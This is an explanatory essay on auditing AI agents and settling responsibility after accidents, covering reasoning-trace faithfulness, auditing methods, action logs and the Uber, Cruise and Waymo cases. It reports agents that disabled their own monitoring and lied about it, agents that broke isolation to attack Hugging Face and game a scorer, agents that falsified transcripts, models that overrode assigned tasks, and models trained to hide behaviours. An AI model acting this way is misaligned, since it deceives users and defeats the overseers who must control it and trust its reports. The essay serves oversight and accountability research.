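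*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalise it. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that the models could still reach the correct answer. An auditor could test the maintenance agent in the same way. If she edits its trace so that the wear exceeds the limit and the agent still postpones the inspection, its decision probably didn't depend on the sentence about wear.

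*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether part A is heavier than part B and when asked whether B is heavier than A, with a plausible argument each time.

Models trained to reason at length do better on these tests, but not perfectly. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without that training. The comparison used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Faithfulness also depends on the task and, according to the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where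 and How Preference Cues* (2026), on how the experimenter delivers the cue. A good score on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a maintenance agent's explanations are faithful. An auditor would learn more by testing the agent with notes planted in its own work orders.

Some researchers object that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. This matters less to an auditor than to a scientist, because the auditor mainly wants to know whether the note changed the decision. A bigger problem is that a planted hint may be more conspicuous than the influences that matter in ordinary work, so a model could pass the test and still leave those influences out of its explanations.

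Attackers also plant hints through prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in an email, web page or database for an instruction (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). In one benchmark cited there, about a quarter of attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. If the trace doesn't mention the attacker's text, an investigator who relies on the trace will look for the cause in the wrong place.

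A trace can look responsible to a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that silently override the task they were given. GPT-4o's traces typically covered the structure of the documents and left out the override. Claude's contained reasonable-looking thoughts about safety, but the model had replaced its assigned task with a safety evaluation. These models are no longer current, but an auditor still needs the instruction as well as the trace. Encouragingly, when a model reasoned explicitly towards doing the task faithfully, it almost always did so.

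### Why researchers want the reasoning to stay readable

A trace can be useful without reporting everything that influenced the model. To prevent harm, a monitor only has to notice a harmful plan, and a model that needs written steps to solve a hard problem may have to write the plan down. Monitorability, the researchers' term for how well a trace lets a monitor notice such plans, is different from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* notes that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

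*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) divides monitorability into five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be in language that people can read, and it must reflect what the model actually computes. The monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions with the reasoning and 89% without it, the reasoning adds very little, even if it is completely faithful.

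Several of these conditions weakened in 2026. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and a large increase in the tasks it can complete without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although it found the reasoning legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. These are the developers' own assessments, made with different methods, so they can't show which model is easiest to monitor. But all three companies report that monitoring has become harder, and none gains from reporting it.

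Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. Many researchers therefore want developers to avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning during training, even when it is unpleasant to read. Developers also have a commercial incentive to drop written reasoning, because models that reason in internal numbers instead of words could be faster and more capable.

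Davies and Bearman want developers to publish one indicator for each condition. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, but each indicator has been reported by at least one of them, so the demand is realistic. But publication alone may not protect readable reasoning, since OpenAI disclosed the decline in GPT-6 Astra and still released the model.

The first indicator is whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning, since they can't check the other four without it. Developers have reasons to refuse, because competitors could train on the traces and some traces contain dangerous information. But limited access is feasible. OpenAI gave it to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. OpenAI's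 communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary, which weakens it as audit evidence.

### A false denial and 1,300 transcripts

An agent's statements to its user are weaker evidence than its reasoning trace. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened safety monitoring during a task and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. An auditor who had only asked the agent would have recorded the monitoring as intact. OpenAI said the behaviour could be a "benign" form of excessive persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

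METR used much richer records when it investigated OpenAI's agents that summer. In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. They traced a random sample of messages back to the actions that produced them and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

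To infer motives, the investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every reason that appeared in each agent's reasoning. An agent could have several tags.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the test's automated scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding task solutions or other agents' past attempts | 89 |
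| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. METR had no time to check the tags in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But the general conclusion is credible because both the reasoning and the activity on the board support it. Before the attack, most of that activity was joint projects to fool the scorer.

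The agents were also frank in their reasoning traces, often writing that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This case is probably the best evidence so far that reasoning traces can reveal intentions that matter for safety.

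The investigators could not test the motives by experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. If some agents had been rerun with that belief corrected and had lost interest in the attack, the case for the motive would have been much stronger.

Agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded actions were not the ones they had taken. All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. The reasoning in this incident may therefore have been more trustworthy than parts of the action record, the reverse of what an auditor would normally expect.

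METR also relied on AI analysts that it did not fully trust. People could read only a small part of the long transcripts, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was assessing. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the analysts but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

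### Searching a model for a hidden behaviour

Unlike investigators after an incident, an auditor who examines a model before release doesn't know even roughly what to look for. The model's own account may be useless if it learned in training to conceal something. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem with a blind auditing experiment in which teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective.

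Testing a single model can't show which auditing methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a particular country. They trained each behaviour using either example conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. After this training, the models rarely admitted to the behaviour when asked.

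The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

| What the AI auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
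| Many replies for which another program had written the opening words | 51.6% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. They use many varied prompts to get the model to produce text in unusual formats, where its training not to confess is less effective. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

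Access to a model's internals added little to auditing success. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or altered the numbers inside the model. Among models given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for those that had learned the behaviour from documents, but left it at about 34% for those that had learned it from example conversations. The stronger training against confession made auditing harder still, and tools that had helped on easy models often made results worse.

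This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by inspecting an agent's internals, but it reflects the auditor's skill as well as the quality of the tools. Some tools produced accurate clues that the AI auditor ignored, lost among irrelevant results or failed to turn into a hypothesis. A stronger model or a team of specialists might have used the clues better. The scoring was also generous, since the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate each false accusation.

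How often the auditor found each behaviour depended on the method. With chat alone, the auditor identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With summaries from the automated program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the tendency to defer in 41. An auditor should therefore use several methods.

### What a record of actions can settle

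Neither the agent's statements nor its internals give a dependable account of its reasons, so auditors can rely more on a record of what it did. A useful record contains the instructions and documents the agent received, each tool call with its result, the agent's permissions at the time and any human approval. The maintenance agent's record would include the planner's note, the change to the inspection date and the name of the supervisor who approved it.

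| Question about the postponed inspection | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The log of inputs |
| What did it change? | The log of tool calls, compared with the maintenance database |
| Who allowed it? | The permissions in force and the approval record |
| Did the supervisor understand what she approved? | An interview with her; the log shows only that she approved it |
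| Would the agent have acted differently without the note? | Repeated runs of the same model with the note removed |
| Why did the agent give the note that much weight? | The reasoning trace may suggest an answer, which somebody then has to test |

A complete, authentic log can answer the first three questions, which concern what happened and under whose authority, but the other three require more than a log of actions. Suppose the auditor reruns the agent 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, and the agent postpones the inspection in 70 of the runs with the note and 10 of the runs without it. The note clearly influences the decision, even if no trace mentions it. To run this experiment, the auditor needs the stored inputs and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time anyone asks.

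Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that fluent explanations can take the place of evidence. People usually signal when they are unsure, whereas language models sound much the same whether or not they have good grounds. He also points out that a colleague who signs off a change is responsible for it by default, because others can question or sanction her. When an agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided in advance who is. The log should therefore name both the agent and the person or department that authorised it.

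Records of human approval need particular care as evidence. If the agent sends a supervisor 300 requests a day and she approves each within two seconds, the log shows that she had the authority and used it, but it is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the decisions.

The falsified transcripts in METR's investigation show why an agent must not be able to write or edit its own log. The database that holds the inspection dates and the server that carries out the change can each record it independently. If these records differ from the agent's transcript, the auditor knows something is wrong.

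### Claims that a server can check

A log helps after an agent has acted, but Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose a check beforehand. The agent fills in a structured set of claims about its proposed action instead of writing a free-form justification. These claims include the action's purpose, the tool, the rule that permits the action, its expected effect, its risk and any untrusted material in the agent's context. The server compares the claims with its own records of the user's request, the current policy and the tool's properties.

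Some comparisons are numerical. If $b$ is the number of records that an action may affect, the server requires

$$b(\text{proposed action}) \le b(\text{agent's claim}) \le b(\text{authorised request}).$$

Suppose the airline has authorised the maintenance agent to move up to ten inspections. The agent proposes to move three and claims it will move at most five. The claim passes, because 3 ≤ 5 ≤ 10. If the agent proposes to move eight and still claims at most five, the claim fails. An ordinary permission check would not detect this discrepancy, because eight is within the authorised limit.

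The server then does one of three things:

- It allows a low- or medium-risk action if the claims match the records.
- It sends the action to a person if evidence is missing, the agent reports high uncertainty or the agent has understated the risk.
- It denies the action if a claim contradicts a hard fact, or if the agent fails to declare untrusted material.

The agent's claims can never give it more authority than it already has. The server becomes stricter if the agent reports high uncertainty, but does not become more lenient if it reports confidence. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable self-reports, since the agent gains nothing by sounding confident.

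Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the server gave the specified result in all of them. It allowed none of the 96 that contained a hard contradiction. This shows that the program follows its specification, but the same people wrote both the specification and the tests. Agreement fell to 156 of 224 attempts when hosted language models had to produce the claims. In another test, based on a public benchmark of attacks on agents, the existing safeguards had already stopped all 12 harmful proposals from going straight through. The new check changed these results to outright denials, which is useful but doesn't show that it would stop attacks other safeguards miss.

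The scheme also relies on the server's records being correct. It gives no protection if an attacker has changed them, if an approved tool contains malicious code or if the agent can act without going through the server. Zhu and Wang require the server to repeat the checks when a person approves a delayed action, but they have not yet tested that step.

For the postponed brake inspection, the server could confirm that the agent used the right tool, moved a permitted number of inspections and acted under a current policy. If the airline classed the planner's note as untrusted, the agent would also have to declare that the note was in its context. The agent can add whether the note influenced it, but the server has no record to check this against and treats it as advisory. An agent that postponed the inspection only because of Friday's flight could therefore pass every check.

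## What evidence settles responsibility after an accident?

Safety investigators and courts may examine the same crash for different purposes. Investigators want to prevent another crash, so they look for everything that contributed, including decisions that broke no law. A court decides whether a particular person or company must pay or be punished, and it can stop once it knows enough to decide.

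The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious transport accidents without assigning fault. Federal law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, so an injured person can't use the board's conclusions to prove their case.

| Proceeding | What it has to decide | What it needs to know about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What contributed, and how to prevent a repeat | What the agent did, why, and where else the same cause could act |
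| Criminal trial | Whether a person or company committed an offence | Mainly what the accused knew and did about the agent's limits |
| Negligence claim | Whether a lack of reasonable care caused the harm | Whether a careful company would have found the fault |
| Product liability claim | Whether a defective product caused the harm | Whether it was less safe than people may expect, for whatever reason |
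| Permit decision | Whether the agent may stay in service | Whether the dangerous behaviour is likely to recur |

### What a recorder should keep

EASA's objective EXP-09 requires a company to record the data needed to explain afterwards how a system behaved and interacted with its user, and to provide a way to retrieve them. EASA lists five ways of complying. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as it operates. Two of the five cover routine monitoring, where the airline and the manufacturer need enough data to detect departures from expected behaviour, measure how serious they are and follow trends.

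After an accident, an investigator should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain what happened. She should also be able to tell when cooperation between the system and its user broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation, because a log of messages doesn't show whether the pilot read them. An aircraft's recorder needs crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power. Investigators also need help finding the recorder in the wreckage, and software that converts its data into a readable form.

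EASA wrote its five accident provisions for official safety investigations, not judicial or insurance inquiries. None of them mentions keeping a runnable copy of the model. This is a serious gap, because an investigator can't test what caused an action without rerunning the version of the model that took it.

Recorders in road vehicles are usually much simpler. A conventional event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a second device for automated lane keeping, which logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Together, the two devices can usually establish whether the driver or the system was in control, which is often an insurer's first question. For the car that braked for a shop sign's reflection, their records would show that the system was driving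 and braked hard, but would contain no information about the sign.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. The internal state might include the rule that fired if the robot uses hand-written rules, but for a neural network it may be millions of numbers per decision, which are as unreadable as the weights. It is better to store the exact inputs, any random numbers the policy used and a copy of the weights, so that an investigator can recompute the internal state.

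### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is probably the best-documented case of this kind. At 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber was testing its own driving system in the car. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The automated driving system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted the object's path and planned the car's movements around it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the system's log.

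| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
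| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

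(The car lost a little speed before the alert because it was approaching a planned right turn.)

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software kept treating her as a new object that had never moved. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history of positions, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it.

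Uber had also written a special rule for emergencies, defined as situations requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden change in braking. In these situations, the software held back the brakes for one second in case it was a false alarm or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, but did not brake harder to make the impact less severe.

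The braking limit made a large difference. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, the software's limit of 7 m/s² and the 9 m/s² that police measured for this car on this road give

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 21 \text{ m}.$$

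Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. The collision was unavoidable at that point only under the limits Uber had set.

### The causes, and the prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

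Some of Uber's failures were in the design. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely met people doing so. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supported its results. The same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

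Uber's management also failed. The company had no safety division, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, even though these reviews had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos.

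The camera footage showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction. A television show had been streaming on her video service account for the whole trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at work messages on another phone on her knee. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so the NTSB's conclusion about the personal phone is an inference, though a reasonable one, since the video shows her putting a phone there before the trip.

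Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons in her one-page letter. She also warned that the video of the collision probably misrepresented the events, and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. The request was sensible because the video makes the street look much darker than it was. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away.

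Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. Nobody else faced criminal charges. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Would an explanation have changed the findings?

An explanation from the driving system would not have changed most of the findings. The evidence against Vasquez came from video, phone records and the tablet's log. Investigators learned about the braking rule from Uber's account of its design, and about the company's management from interviews and documents.

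The log already contained something close to an explanation. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car did not brake because the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle travelling along the next lane. This is a faithful account of the decision, although the label and the predicted path were wrong. Investigators could see the mistake because the system worked in stages and recorded each stage's output.

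A policy that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may produce no such labels. After a similar crash, its log might record only that the car kept going towards a woman in plain view. Investigators would have to edit the recording and rerun the policy to find out whether it had failed to detect her or had misjudged where she was going. The Tempe investigation is therefore poor evidence that investigators can investigate newer systems without explanations.

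Even in Tempe, an explanation of the classifier might have improved one finding. The NTSB attributes the system's failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. But by the NTSB's own description, the software could recognise pedestrians anywhere and only failed to allow for them crossing away from a crosswalk. That omission explains some of the bad predictions but not the changing labels. If investigators had found, for example, that the bicycle beside her caused the labels to change, they could have asked whether people pushing prams or wheelchairs were also at risk.

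Uber could repair the software without knowing this. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere and brake immediately in an emergency. When the company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the new version could avoid this crash, though it came from Uber. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation can't show which changes were necessary.

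### Cruise's disclosure and Waymo's freeway driving

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, got into trouble over what it told regulators about a crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, complained that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension covered permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.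 In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The technical cause was fairly clear. Cruise reported that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over. The recording showed what the car did, so the regulator needed the whole recording more than a better explanation method. If Cruise had also controlled the explanation, it could have omitted the dragging from that too.

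From 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", although no one had been injured and no account of the cause had been published. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo stressed that the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, and paused its freeway rides in other states.

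The decision seems justified despite Waymo's good injury record, because a car that drives into a closed lane can kill a road worker and the company had already tried to fix the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May. In June, Waymo had described more than a dozen such incidents in a federal recall report. Waymo called the November incidents largely isolated, which is hard to reconcile with that history.

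Waymo now has to show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It could do this without explaining the earlier failures if the cars approached enough closures without entering any, but the test closures would have to resemble the ones the cars fail to recognise. One repair has already failed, and an engineer who knows why the cars entered closures is much better placed to choose the test cases.

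According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must report more data under the new regulations, and the department may restrict or suspend a permit if cars enter an area that emergency responders have closed to them.

### Liability when nobody can prove the cause

Product liability is usually strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable if its defective product injures someone, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

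The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so a car sold in 2025 normally stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2028. However, the new directive's recitals treat a product as newly placed on the market when a software update substantially modifies it, which may bring some older cars under the new rules.

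Suppose the car that braked for a reflection went on sale in 2027, and the injured motorcyclist sues its manufacturer. He must normally prove the defect, his injury and the causal link between them. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form.

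The court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The car breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.
- Even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and the motorcyclist shows that a defect is likely.

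The last presumption can also cover the causal link. The claimant can rely on it without explaining how the AI system works or why that makes the case difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules make an unexplained action a financial risk for the manufacturer. If its engineers can't say why the car braked, the manufacturer will find it hard to rebut a presumption that the car was defective. The rules therefore give companies a reason to keep good records and investigate properly, without requiring every agent to explain itself.

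But the motorcyclist still has to show that a defect is likely, and braking hard beside a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't look like an obvious malfunction. He needs the recording, and probably an expert who can rerun the policy without the reflection. The manufacturer must disclose evidence it has, including documents it must compile from existing material, but this duty may not require it to run new experiments. For a claim like his, access to the model may help more than the presumption.

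### Who has the evidence, and who gets the blame

A common objection to placing legal duties on the users of learned agents is that they often lack the technical evidence to defend themselves. A taxi company may have to answer for a crash while the manufacturer holds the logs and the model. Even the NTSB, with its strong powers and experienced staff, relied on Uber to play back the sensor data and on Uber and Volvo to run the simulations, and an individual driver has far less leverage over a manufacturer.

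The anthropologist Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A human operator can be blamed for a system over which she had only limited control, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Vasquez's case only partly fits this description. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding. Vasquez therefore had a real chance to prevent the death, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible.

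Prosecuting her alone is much harder to justify. The NTSB observed that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and become less watchful as the system becomes more reliable. Uber's emergency rule depended on a person doing this monitoring, yet the company removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and it rarely checked the videos. Her lawyer told the court that with only one employee in the car, an accident was a matter of time.

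The available evidence may also favour this outcome. A camera recorded Vasquez's eyes, and a log recorded when she touched the wheel. The company's failures were many decisions made by different people over several months. EXP-09 would preserve what the agent and its user did, but not who approved the one-second delay, what risks they considered or why they thought one operator was enough. Unless investigators can also obtain records of the company's decisions, a better recorder in the car will mostly add evidence about the operator.
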